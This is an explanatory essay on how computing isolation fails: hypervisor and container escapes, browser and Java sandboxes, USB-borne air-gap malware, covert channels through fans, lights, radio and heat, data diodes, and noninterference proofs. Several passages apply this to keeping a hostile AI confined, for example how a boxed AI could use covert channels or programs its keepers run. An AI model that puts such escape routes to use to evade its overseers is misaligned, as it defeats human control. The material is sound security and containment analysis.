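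Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the kernel's developers traced the fault to a version of Linux from 2008, and that Yibelo read about 32 bytes of host memory per packet on the production servers of Vercel, a cloud company. He went further only on his own machines, where his team ran code as root on the host, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, and crashed a server along with all its guests.

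The attack needed little more than a guest with a virtual network card of the common "virtio" type. The kernel's security team assumed that a program needed no special rights in the guest, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE assumed that it needed some, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

Yibelo later took over a host running Firecracker, which imitates only a handful of devices to keep its attack surface small. The flaw he exploited was in the code behind one of them, the network card. However, he ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which no provider is supposed to do. The jailer limits what a hijacked Firecracker process can do, but it is less clear how much it would help against an attacker who can alter the host kernel's memory, as Yibelo had done in his laboratory. Amazon said its own services were unaffected.

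In November, researchers at Terra Security described another flaw in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) explains that the processor uses a pointer to find the page table the hypervisor keeps for a guest. If an inner guest received a certain reset signal, KVM did not restore the outer guest's pointer, which still pointed to memory the kernel had released. An outer guest that succeeded in placing its own data there could write its own page table.

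The researchers had root access in a virtual machine rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean. From there, they could read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, which can include other customers' data on a shared server. They tested writing to host memory only on their own server, where they changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. Many other providers in their survey were safe because those companies had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD machines.

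A 2022 security fix introduced this flaw. It corrected how KVM handled one kind of reset but did not account for the pointer. A fully updated AMD server with nested virtualization would therefore have contained Januscape, PwnEscape and this flaw for more than three years before the first of them became public in July 2026.

### Which parts fail most

Famous escapes may not be typical. Perez-Botero and colleagues collected every flaw in Xen and KVM that four public databases listed by July 2012 (59 for Xen and 38 for KVM) and sorted them by the part of the hypervisor at fault.

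| Part at fault | Xen | KVM |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated devices, including simplified ones for modified guests | 20 (34%) | 15 (39%) |
| Virtual processors | 6 (10%) | 11 (29%) |
| Shadow page tables | 4 (7%) | 2 (5%) |
| Interrupts and timers | 2 (3%) | 4 (11%) |
| Traps and direct requests to the hypervisor | 6 (10%) | 3 (8%) |
| Management software and add-ons | 21 (36%) | 3 (8%) |

Emulated devices accounted for more than a third of the flaws in both Xen and KVM, which agrees with the VM/370 study. Management software was just as large a source of flaws in Xen. A guest could trigger 42 of Xen's flaws and 25 of KVM's, and in more than half of these cases an ordinary program in the guest could do it. Not all of these flaws would have allowed an escape. Roughly half threatened secrecy, integrity and availability together, and the next largest group could only cause a crash or similar interruption.

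Gkortzis, Rizou and Spinellis, in *An empirical analysis of vulnerabilities in virtualization technologies*, studied a larger sample covering eight hypervisors up to July 2016. They counted 540 flaws, some more than once because they affected several products. They sorted these by type of mistake, so their results cannot show whether devices were still the weakest part. Faulty permissions and access controls made up almost 20%, failures to check input about 13%, and memory errors of the kind behind Cloudburst about 10%. The databases gave no type for another 126, or 23%.

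Xen had 222 of the 540 flaws, about three times as many as KVM or ESXi, but that does not make Xen three times as dangerous. Gkortzis and colleagues point out that open-source projects discuss their flaws in public, whereas proprietary vendors often find and repair theirs internally. Perez-Botero and colleagues left out VMware's products and Microsoft's Hyper-V because outsiders knew too little about how they worked. The counts in both studies therefore depend on where people looked and what they reported, as well as on where the flaws were.

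Recent escapes suggest a shift away from attacks on imitated devices. None of the four KVM escapes in the table since 2021 used a flaw in an imitated device. Three used flaws in code for nested virtual machines or page tables, and the fourth used a flaw in the host's network code. This may be partly because researchers have changed targets. Wilhelm notes that newer replacements for QEMU, including Firecracker, are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors behind earlier escapes. That gives attackers more reason to look at KVM itself.

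Attackers still escape through devices elsewhere. In a 2025 contest, the security company Synacktiv escaped from VMware Workstation through an imitated disk controller. Perez-Botero and colleagues recommended that hypervisors offer a few well-made devices instead of a large collection. Operators can limit other features in the same way. A host that does not allow nested virtualization is safe from Januscape, and a guest without a network card cannot send the packets that PwnEscape needs. But every guest needs page tables and trapped instructions, and a useful one also needs a way to return its results.

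### What an escape sells for

Companies pay researchers who report flaws privately, and the payments roughly indicate what an escape is worth. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). An escape from ESXi won $200,000 at Pwn2Own in Berlin in 2026 (CipherWatch, 2026). In August 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox, with a limit of $50,000 per report. Yibelo received that amount for PwnEscape.

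Many people thought $50,000 was too little for a flaw that affected hosts worldwide. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer who claimed the flaw would fetch a million dollars underground. He offered no evidence of such a sale, but a secret buyer would probably have to pay more than a legitimate company because the seller gives up public credit and takes a legal risk.

These payments are a poor guide to how much time and money it takes to find an escape. Yibelo's team needed three days and spent less than $700 on the AI model, not counting their own time or years of training. Wilhelm's exploit took weeks. The published cases are also the successes, and nobody records how many people search for months and find nothing. But a government or a large criminal group could afford even a million dollars.

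### How hypervisors have held up in use

Escapes look less common relative to the number of virtual machines in use. Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that the software was already running millions of customers' workloads and handling trillions of requests a month. These customers choose what code they run on the shared hardware, and any of them could be an attacker.

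There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a hypervisor flaw to break into another customer's virtual machine at a large public cloud. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said there were no known attacks using Januscape. Cybernews reports none using PwnEscape, and The Hacker News reports none outside research using the November flaw. Providers also have defences that are not apparent from the published flaws. Wilhelm assumed that the big providers do not rely on an unmodified QEMU, and DigitalOcean repaired its hosts before the November flaw became public.

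The attacks on ESXi in 2025 show that some attackers do use escapes, though they may often not need to. PCQuest reports that in September 2026 a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in vCenter, the software administrators use to manage many ESXi hosts. An intruder who controls vCenter can reach the guest virtual machines without escaping from one, and stolen passwords can give the same access.

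The lack of known attacks is better evidence about criminals than about spies. Criminals who could move freely between a cloud's customers would probably steal or extort on a scale that victims noticed, so such attacks are unlikely to have been common. A spy who copied a few keys and left might never be discovered. The Hacker News reported that there was no guidance for detecting past use of the November flaw, and an intruder with full control of a host could alter its logs.

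## Containers, browser sandboxes and language runtimes

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which takes up memory and has to start before the confined program can. People who run thousands of short programs a day have reason to want a lighter form of isolation. Containers put the isolation boundary at the host kernel's system calls. Browsers put it around a process with almost no rights, and Java put it inside a single process.

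### Containers on a shared kernel

Suppose the firm's owner runs the tax program in a container. A small program called a runtime, usually runc, assembles the container from several separate Linux kernel features and then starts the tax program inside it.

Namespaces limit which parts of the system are visible to the program. The kernel gives it its own list of processes, its own network connections and its own directory tree, so the tax program might be the only process on its list, and the payroll folder might appear to be the whole disk. The program cannot name a file outside that tree, just as it cannot address memory missing from its page table. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the program can use, according to SKAO's *How containers work*, a guide for a radio telescope's software developers. These quotas stop the program from using up resources that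 other programs need, but they don't hide anything from it.

A system-call filter refuses some requests to the kernel outright. Docker, the best-known container software, has a permissive default filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) report in *AI Code Sandboxes* that it allowed 361 system calls unconditionally when they checked it in May 2026.

The host's kernel handles every system call that the filter allows. The trusted computing base is therefore the whole Linux kernel plus the container runtime, and the attack surface is several hundred system calls. According to MITRE, a hypervisor's attack surface is typically smaller.

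By default, the root user inside a Docker container is also root on the host, limited only by the container's restrictions. A user namespace removes this risk by treating root inside the container as an ordinary user outside it. iVision's *Most important container security setting* points out that the two main container projects disagree on priorities. Docker's first recommendation is to run programs as an ordinary user, while LXC, an older system, puts user namespaces first.

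### Escapes through runc

The container runtime runs as root on the host, and while it sets up or enters a container, it handles files that an attacker may control. The main runc escapes all happened during this setup or entry.

In 2019, Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski showed that a malicious container could overwrite runc's program file on the host. The attacker's code would run as root the next time anybody used runc. In the 2024 flaw, runc left open a reference to a directory on the host while starting a container, and the container could follow that reference to the host's other files.

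Three more flaws became public in November 2025, when the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai published an advisory. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, notes that suppliers on a security mailing list had received it about three weeks earlier. The first flaw involved the way runc protects some of the kernel's control files, which is to cover them with a harmless substitute. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that runc did not properly check the substitute, so an attacker could swap it for a link to a control file and then change that file. The second flaw was a similar mistake with the container's console. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces the third to an incomplete fix for a different runc flaw from 2019.

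The namespaces worked as designed in these cases, but the program that set them up was at fault. The review *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes an analysis of 59 flaws in 11 runtimes with similar findings. All nine demonstration exploits the analysis identified depended on parts of the host being exposed inside the container. A defence based on user namespaces blocked seven of them.

Exploiting the 2025 flaws required some control over the files or settings from which a container starts. An AI confined to a running container might not have that control, but a coding agent that builds and starts containers would have it.

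### Flaws in the shared kernel

A kernel flaw can let a program escape its container even if runc works correctly. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in which a single wrong character reversed a check in the kernel's packet-filtering code, allowing an ordinary user to become root and break out of a container. The kernel's developers fixed it on 5 February 2026 by changing one line. Researchers published a working exploit in April and another team published a detailed one in June, by which time anyone who had not updated was in real danger.

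This flaw illustrates a drawback of user namespaces, which blocked most of the runtime exploits but can also enlarge the kernel's attack surface. A program that creates its own user namespace is nominally root inside it, so the kernel lets it use features, including the packet filter, that an ordinary user could not otherwise reach. An operator can avoid much of this problem by creating the user namespace from outside and forbidding the program to create more.

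Worse flaws came in the spring. *Fragnesia and friends*, by an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, counts four major ones in about 14 days, all variations on one pattern. They involved the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Containers share this cache because the kernel has only one for the whole machine.

The engineer tried the first of these flaws, Copy Fail, inside a container on Red Hat's OpenShift platform. He became root in the container almost immediately but could not reach the host. An earlier Red Hat post, *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), had warned that default controls were probably not stopping the flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because an attacker can gain root inside a container without escaping to the host. Both accounts promote Red Hat's own products. One engineer's failure to escape is also weak evidence about what a more persistent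 attacker could do.

### Containers left open by their operators

Many escapes need no software flaw, because the program uses only access that an operator has given it. An operator can start a container in privileged mode, which turns off most of its restrictions, or give it write access to the host's folders, or leave Docker's control interface within its reach.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built 18 practice escapes for testing AI models and had experts rate their difficulty. The experts thought a security professional could exploit some misconfigurations in less than half an hour. They rated most of the escapes that relied on flaws in runc or the kernel as harder.

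Sometimes the product's developers make the mistake instead of the operator. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined Daytona, a product for running code written by AI, and found that it starts every container in privileged mode. This setting is hard-coded, so a customer who wants to restore the system-call filter has to modify the product. The researchers also ran 28 checks for details of the host that a program could read from inside a container. In Daytona, a program could read ten of them, including the disks' serial numbers, which would let it recognise the same machine later.

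The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A careful operator can find a misconfiguration before the confined program runs. A known flaw needs an update. An unknown flaw has no specific remedy, though further layers of protection might limit the damage. Good configuration is not enough by itself. *From Hypervisor to Container* cites a 2018 study in which 50 of 88 exploits worked against containers with default settings. In that study, the kernel's access controls and system-call filters did more to stop programs gaining privileges than namespaces and control groups did. Docker and the kernel have changed a good deal since, so the proportion may no longer hold.

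The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published guidance on containers in February 2024 (LexisNexis, 2024), does not regard an ordinary container as a strong boundary. According to Marchand and colleagues, the Centre advises operators to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum and to put a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges that the program doesn't need.

Some specialists have since become more pessimistic. After the flaws of 2026, the security blogger raesene concluded in *Do Containers Still Contain?* that anyone running potentially hostile code should assume it can reach the host. A post on longform.social objects to dismissing containers just because they are weaker than virtual machines. It argues that a hardened container does isolate programs, even if a default one does not, but concedes that flaws from 2019, 2022 and 2024 affected correctly configured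 containers.

Both sides could accept the Centre's advice to use the container as an inner layer. In the case of an AI box, the pessimists have the stronger argument, because its keepers have to assume from the start that the code is hostile. Many developers of AI agents have not followed the advice. Marchand and colleagues observe that much open-source agent software relies on plain Docker for speed and compatibility.

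### Why a web page's code needs two flaws

Most web pages contain JavaScript, so browsers constantly run code written by strangers. To run it quickly, the browser translates it into machine code on the fly. The translator is complicated, and attackers regularly find mistakes in it. To limit the damage from such mistakes, Chrome's designers released the browser in 2008 with the code that handles pages, called the renderer, in a separate process with almost no rights. A renderer cannot open the user's files or start other programs itself. It has to send a request to the main browser process, which decides whether to act on it.

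An attacker who takes over the renderer can therefore do little except calculate and send messages. To reach the user's files, the attacker needs a second flaw, this one in the main process, the graphics software or the operating system. All three belong to the trusted computing base. The attack surface is the messages they accept from the renderer, plus the few system calls the renderer can still make.

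In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google threat researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for under 10% of them, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022, while operating systems accounted for 39. The researchers interpret the drop in the browsers' share as a sign that hardening works, but they also believe attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if browsers were no safer.

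Less reassuringly, attackers in 2025 seem to have found flaws for the second stage of an attack about as often as for the first. Codekeeper's *Google Patches Eight Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited Throughout 2025* places four of the eight in the JavaScript engine and the other four in graphics and the sandbox's own protections, though eight is a small sample.

Charrier and colleagues describe five sandbox escapes discovered in 2025, each specific to certain operating systems or hardware rather than a general flaw in the browser sandbox. One depended on how Chrome handled a special value used by Windows, one was in Android's system software, and three involved the graphics software for Qualcomm, Arm or Apple hardware. Two of the graphics attacks combined three flaws, one each in the renderer, the graphics process, and the kernel or a driver.

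By Madnick and Donovan's multiplication, such a chain would be very unlikely if three people had to find the flaws independently. But companies that sell spyware to governments collect flaws of every kind and combine them. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Requiring a second flaw still makes an attack harder and gives defenders another chance to stop it, since repairing any one flaw breaks the chain.

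A Samsung phone flaw shows what happens without a second layer of protection. A system service scanned incoming pictures, including ones received over WhatsApp, with an image library that was not sandboxed. A single memory error in the library was enough to give attackers access to every photo and video stored on the phone. Google has not confirmed that attackers used this flaw before Samsung fixed it, but it did record attacks on two other flaws that worked under the same conditions.

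### Java's sandbox and its removal

Java applets, introduced in 1995, were small programs that a web page could run in the visitor's browser. They appeared long before browsers ran web content in restricted processes. Java's designers relied on the language itself to confine applets. The runtime checked each applet's code before running it, to ensure that the applet could not construct its own memory addresses or treat one kind of data as another. The applet could then reach the outside world only by calling Java's own library, and a component called the security manager decided which calls to allow.

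If the tax program were an applet, it would call a library method to open a file. The method would call the security manager, which would check back through the chain of callers and block the request if any of them lacked permission. Some library methods have to do things their callers are not allowed to do, such as reading a font file to display text, so trusted code could authorize a request itself, and the security manager would not check the callers further back.

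This put the runtime and the whole library in the trusted computing base, and most of the library in the attack surface. The library ran with full rights in the same process as the applet. If an applet could get a single library method to use those rights on its behalf, or could switch off the security manager through a flaw in the runtime, no other barrier protected the user's files.

Princeton researchers were publishing such flaws by 1996. In 2012, the Flashback malware used one to infect about 600,000 Macs, and in January 2013 the US government advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Philipp Holzinger and colleagues later studied 87 public exploits from more than ten years and traced them to nine recurring weaknesses. Many of these involved trusted methods acting on behalf of untrusted callers, a design weakness that remained after individual methods were repaired.

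Browser makers dropped the Java plug-in, and in 2021 Java's developers marked the security manager for removal. Few people used it on servers, and it took a lot of work to maintain. The developers said more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to elevate privileges. Java 24 permanently disabled the security manager in March 2025. The developers recommended using containers, hypervisors or the operating system's controls to confine Java code from outside.

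Commercial reasons played a part, since more users might have justified the upkeep. But the developers did not replace the feature with a better boundary inside the process. JavaScript engines have also had many flaws, and browsers still use them partly because an attacker who exploits one of those flaws gains control of only the renderer.

### gVisor and Firecracker

Two newer designs are meant to keep the speed of a container while exposing much less of the host. Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel called the Sentry between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process, written in the memory-safe language Go, and it handles most of the program's system calls itself. It needs few of the host's system calls, so a strict filter can block the rest.

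Firecracker keeps the hypervisor but removes most of the emulated hardware. Agache and colleagues report that it has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. It does not emulate a graphics card or a floppy disk controller, so it could not have had the flaws behind Cloudburst or VENOM.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran products based on each design on the same machine. The second row below is for a test in which a Python program loaded two data analysis libraries.

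| | Container (Daytona) | gVisor | Firecracker (in the product E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that receives the program's system calls | The host's | The Sentry | The guest's own |
| Different host system calls used in the test | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| Host system calls the filter allows | No filter | 84 | 55 |
| Host details disclosed, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers measure how much host code an attacker could reach, and the researchers caution that this is not a count of the bugs in that code. Product settings can also undo a good design. Arrakis, another of the products, uses a small hypervisor similar to Firecracker, but its default image gave ordinary programs in the guest access to nested virtualization, the feature behind Januscape.

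gVisor has a smaller attack surface, but it slows system calls. In 2019, Ethan Young and colleagues found that simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing some files took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked much of the file handling. Programs that mainly calculate slow down little because they seldom call the kernel. Some programs don't run at all because the Sentry leaves out certain system calls, including a few that have been used in kernel exploits.

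Firecracker starts a guest in about an eighth of a second and uses less than five megabytes of extra memory for each one. The overhead was greater for disk access, which reached about 13,000 small reads a second in Agache and colleagues' tests, on hardware capable of 340,000. Guests also had no direct access to a graphics processor, which would rule out running a large AI model in Firecracker, but not running the code that a model writes.

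Both gVisor and Firecracker have had flaws. In 2018, gVisor's filter mistakenly allowed a system call that could rename files on the host. Another flaw that year let a program overwrite the memory of more privileged programs in the same sandbox, but not escape it. Firecracker had a memory error in its emulated socket device in 2019, even though it is written in Rust, because code that handles a guest's memory has to bypass some of Rust's checks. The PwnEscape attack on Firecracker exploited a flaw in the host's network code, which trimming Firecracker could not have fixed.

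Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the engines' developers usually released a fix on the day the flaw was made public in a coordinated announcement. But the self-hosted version of E2B still defaulted to a Firecracker release chosen 399 days earlier, and Arrakis had not updated its hypervisor for more than 15 months. A fifth product, microsandbox, updated its engine, libkrun, every few months, and libkrun had no published flaws. But libkrun also had no public programme of automated testing and had not been studied academically, so nobody can tell from its record whether it is secure or just unexamined.

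## Air gaps and what still crosses them

Virtual machines, containers and browser sandboxes usually run on computers with a network connection, so a program that escapes can reach other machines. An air gap is the absence of any such connection. Suppose the firm's owner runs the tax program on an air-gapped laptop with no other users. The stranger can't log in to it, and none of his own programs shares its cache or memory bus. According to Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems*, a disconnected machine in theory can't catch malware that spreads over the internet or receive an attacker's commands.

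But new tax rates still have to reach the laptop and results have to leave it, and someone will probably carry both on a USB drive. A technician may plug in other equipment to repair the laptop, and anyone in the room can read its screen. The laptop also gives off radio waves, sound, heat and light, which a program can influence. Disconnecting it also makes some older problems worse, because security updates no longer arrive automatically.

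### Malware carried on USB drives

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 attacked Windows computers, spied on their victims, and used USB drives to carry data in and out.

Most of these attacks start on a computer with an internet connection. The attackers infect it by ordinary means, such as an email attachment, and their malware waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive, then copies itself to the drive. An employee carries the drive to the isolated machine, where the malware collects files and hides them on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware sends the files to the attackers.

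In rarer cases, an accomplice on the premises prepares the drive and brings back the stolen data. The Hacker News (2021) names Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as frameworks of this kind, although ESET knew the first two only from leaked documents.

Once the drive is plugged in, something still has to run the malware. Over 75% of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, either to get into the isolated network or to spread within it. Some exploited flaws that let a shortcut run code without user action. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts within a decade. Other frameworks relied on a user opening a decoy document or an altered installer, or on an accomplice running the malware deliberately. In all these cases the network was disconnected, and the failure was in how Windows handled the drive or in the people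 who used it.

About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their operators could not send new instructions to the malware inside, so it performed tasks fixed in advance, such as stealing certain types of file. A capable AI on an isolated machine would be less limited, because it could choose its own next steps.

*Mind The Gap* (2024) lists two of the best-known cases of malware crossing an air gap, agent.btz and Stuxnet. The agent.btz worm infected a classified US military network in 2008. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, Stuxnet reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB device and exploited a flaw in Windows. It eventually destroyed many centrifuges. Searching every drive that left the plant would not have prevented the sabotage, because Stuxnet only needed a way in.

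Attackers also look for less well-protected organizations that exchange files with the target. Trend Micro observed the group Tropic Trooper, which used the USBferry framework, move from a military hospital to the military's isolated network.

It is sometimes harder to establish how data leaves an air-gapped network than how malware gets in. Ramsay, a malware framework discovered in 2020, gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* relays early findings from ESET, whose researchers could not yet determine how the operators retrieved the files.

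Attackers have kept using removable drives since ESET's review. ESET later described attacks by the spying group GoldenJackal on a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and on a European government organization from May 2022 to March 2024. SecurityWeek reports that in the embassy attack, one of the group's tools could deliver programs to air-gapped machines on USB drives and another collected files.

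In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a North Korean campaign whose tools can use a removable drive to carry commands into an air-gapped network and stolen data out. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026) infers the likely target from a decoy document and does not name any isolated network that the tools reached.

Some networks called air-gapped still have a connection. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu a šmírovali ji* describes a June 2026 report on a Chinese group, Velvet Ant, that spied on a network without internet access. The oldest traces dated from 2016. The network could communicate with internal servers, which could communicate with a public web server, so the attackers took over one machine after another until they were inside. They altered the software that checks logins, and without internet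 access, administrators could not simply download clean copies.

### Radio, sound, heat and light

Malware can also send data out without a drive, by controlling what the computer emits. The US National Security Agency uses the code word TEMPEST for unintentional leaks through emissions (side channels) and TEAPOT for deliberate ones (covert channels).

Many secure sites ban speakers and microphones, since a program can use them to send data as sound. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, used the cooling fans instead, which a site can't so easily ban. A fan's main tone depends on how often a blade passes a fixed point. For a fan with $n$ blades turning $R$ times a minute, the frequency in hertz is

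$$f = \frac{nR}{60}.$$

A seven-bladed computer fan hums at about 117 hertz at 1,000 turns a minute and about 187 hertz at 1,600, so malware can use one speed for a zero and the other for a one. In experiments, a phone in the same room picked up encryption keys and passwords from up to eight metres away, at up to 900 bits an hour. People can hear these changes, so the channel is easier to hide when the room is empty.

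The table compares fan noise with other laboratory channels. The figures for radio, heat and the hard drive light come from *LED-it-GO* (2017), those for speakers from *DiskFiltration* (2016), and those for USB power from Choi, Jung and Yoon's *SPECTER* (2026). The highest rate and the longest distance may come from different trials.

| Signal | Highest rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Distance | Receiver |
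|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Under 0.1 seconds | Line of sight | Camera or light sensor |
| Radio from the video card | 480 bits per second | 0.5 seconds | About 5–10 metres | Phone with an FM radio |
| Near-ultrasound from speakers | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 19.7 metres | Computer with a microphone |
| USB power, through a visible change in an attached device | 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | Line of sight | Observer or camera |
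| USB power, through the charging of a phone | 0.25 bits per second | 17 minutes | Length of the cable | The phone, or someone watching its charging indicator |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | Up to 8 metres | Phone with a microphone |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 40 centimetres | Temperature sensors in a neighbouring computer |

Most of these channels could leak a key or password quickly enough to be useful, but none is fast enough for large files. Even the hard drive light would need 63 years to send a terabyte of model weights.

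The published rates are rough. For USBee, a channel that uses radio waves from a USB connection, *LED-it-GO* gives 4,800 bits per second, whereas Choi and colleagues give 160–640. Results also depend heavily on conditions. The USB power channel needs administrative rights on the computer, can set off notifications on the screen, and failed with some of the devices that Choi and colleagues tried. They also got a radio signal from it, but only with the antenna touching the cable.

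An outside attacker must get malware onto the isolated computer and have a receiver nearby. In an AI box, the hostile program may already be there because the keepers installed it. It then mainly needs a receiver, and ordinary devices can serve as one. *SmartAttack* (2025) investigates smartwatches as receivers and describes earlier channels that used a phone's radio, magnetic sensor or accelerometer. A ban on phones near the machine should therefore cover smartwatches too.

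Shielding helps with some channels. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure, blocks radio waves, but low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through it. *ODINI* (2018) describes a way to use such fields to send data out of a cage. Another channel, PowerHammer, sends data by varying the current the computer draws, which a sensor on the electrical wiring picks up. Keeping possible receivers away may be simpler than blocking every kind of emission. For example, locking the machine in an otherwise empty room would stop the heat channel without changing the machine.

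Most of these channels carry data only outwards, but *BitWhisper* (2015) introduced a heat channel that works in both directions between neighbouring computers. At eight bits an hour, it could deliver a short command but would be impractical for sending a new program.

### Why known attackers chose the drive

ESET found no confirmed or suspected use of emissions in any of the 17 frameworks. In the best-known alleged case elsewhere, the researcher Dragos Ruiu claimed in 2013 that malware known as badBIOS was communicating between computers by ultrasound. According to SideChannel's *USB based malware raises suspicions of hostile attacks in air gapped environments*, Ruiu did not share evidence that would have let antivirus companies identify it. Two German researchers then showed that such communication was possible, but this does not establish that badBIOS existed.

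Published alternatives were available to the attackers. Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson described hidden radio transmission from a video card in 1998. The earliest known sample from the 17 frameworks dates from 2005, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*.

A USB drive was a better channel than the hard drive light. An employee who carries a full 16-gigabyte drive out of the building once a week moves an average of about 210,000 bits per second, more than 50 times the light's rate. The drive also works in both directions and needs no receiver near the machine. Staff were already allowed to use it, so the attackers didn't have to bring in equipment that might look suspicious.

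The record therefore suggests that emissions were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they don't work. The record is also incomplete, because ESET discovers new malware mainly through reports from computers that run its products, and isolated machines don't send them. The sample from 2005 belonged to a framework called USBStealer, which nobody described publicly until 2014. Malware that spreads on drives leaves copies on connected computers, where somebody may find them. Malware that used only emissions might leave its code only on the isolated machine, so the record probably undercounts it more.

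ESET advises organizations to first block the methods that attackers have actually used, and only then worry about theoretical ones. This is good advice for most organizations, since attackers usually take the easiest route. But the people confining an AI might ban removable drives altogether, which would give the AI more reason to try harder routes.

### One-way links

An organization that regularly moves data across an air gap can replace the USB drive with a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so its software cannot send anything back along the fibre. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but a software flaw or a wrong setting can let that traffic through. A data diode instead relies on a few pieces of hardware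 that the confined program can't change.

The drawback is that the sender never finds out whether the data arrived. Much network software waits for an acknowledgement, so the sending side needs a program that imitates one. The sender also has to add error correction or send everything more than once. Kang and Moskowitz helped design a compromise called the Pump, which returns acknowledgements but randomizes their timing, because a program on the receiving side could otherwise use the delays to send a message back.

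The right direction for a data diode depends on what the organization wants to protect. A power station can use an outward diode so that engineers elsewhere can read its instruments but nobody can send it commands. An intelligence agency can use an inward diode to bring public documents into a classified network without letting secrets out, which enforces the military's star property in hardware. However, an inward diode could still carry malware like Stuxnet into a plant, and an outward diode could still carry payroll data to an outsider. A diode also doesn't affect what people carry past it on a drive.

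An inward diode would let the tax rates in, but it would stop the results as well as the salaries from leaving through the fibre. Adding an outward diode would let the results out, but the two diodes together would form a two-way connection. The firm could inspect what passes through each one, though it would again be relying on software and people to recognise a hidden message.

An AI's keepers have the same difficulty, because they want its answers. Even if the only output is a screen in a locked room, a person who reads a recommendation and acts on it has carried it across the gap. The same would be true of the tests on air-gapped machines that some people called for in 2026. The risk is greater if the answer is a program. If the keepers copy it to a connected computer and run it, the AI's instructions are running outside the box, even though the air gap is intact. The keepers could try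 the program on a second isolated machine first, but it might behave differently once it detects a network.

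## Proofs that isolation holds

The flaw behind PwnEscape remained in ordinary Linux networking code for 18 years. Testing can cover only some of the inputs a hostile program might send, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. To prove that a kernel isolates programs, its developers must define isolation precisely, describe the kernel in formal logic and show that the description meets the definition. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof.

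### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI published the standard definition of isolation, called noninterference, in 1982. In SRI's summary, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second sees afterwards.

In a toy machine, a secret variable $h$ and a public variable $l$ each hold 0 or 1 and start at 0. The tax program can set $h$ to either value. The stranger's program can flip and read $l$ but cannot read $h$.

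Let $w$ be any sequence of commands from the two programs, and let $\text{out}(w)$ be the value of $l$ that the stranger's program reads at the end. Let $\text{purge}(w)$ be the same sequence without the tax program's commands. The machine has noninterference if, for every $w$,

$$\text{out}(w) = \text{out}(\text{purge}(w)).$$

In other words, the stranger's program would read the same value if the tax program had never run. For example, it reads 1 after "set $h$ to 1, flip $l$" and also after the purged sequence, "flip $l$".

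The stranger's program could also have a "save" command, which sets $l$ to 1 if $h$ is 0 and otherwise does nothing. It would then read 0 after "set $h$ to 1, save" and 1 after "save" alone. The tax program would therefore have sent one bit, although no command copies $h$ into $l$. This is the disk-quota leak that Millen's proof missed.

There are infinitely many sequences, but two conditions are enough to cover them all:

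- No command from the tax program changes $l$.
- After any command from the stranger's program, the new value of $l$ depends only on the old one.

Running a sequence and its purged version side by side shows why. Both start with $l=0$. When the tax program issues a command, the purged run skips it, and $l$ stays the same in both. When the stranger's program issues a command, $l$ changes in the same way in both. The two values of $l$ therefore never differ, however long the sequence is. The original machine meets both conditions, but "save" breaks the second.

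For a real kernel, $l$ stands for everything a program can observe, and the developers have to check every system call. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) similarly requires that each user of a shared machine see exactly what a private machine could have shown them. Both kinds of proof cover only what the model includes. If reading $l$ took longer whenever $h$ was 1, the toy machine would leak, but the proof would still hold because $\text{out}(w)$ records only the value and not the time.

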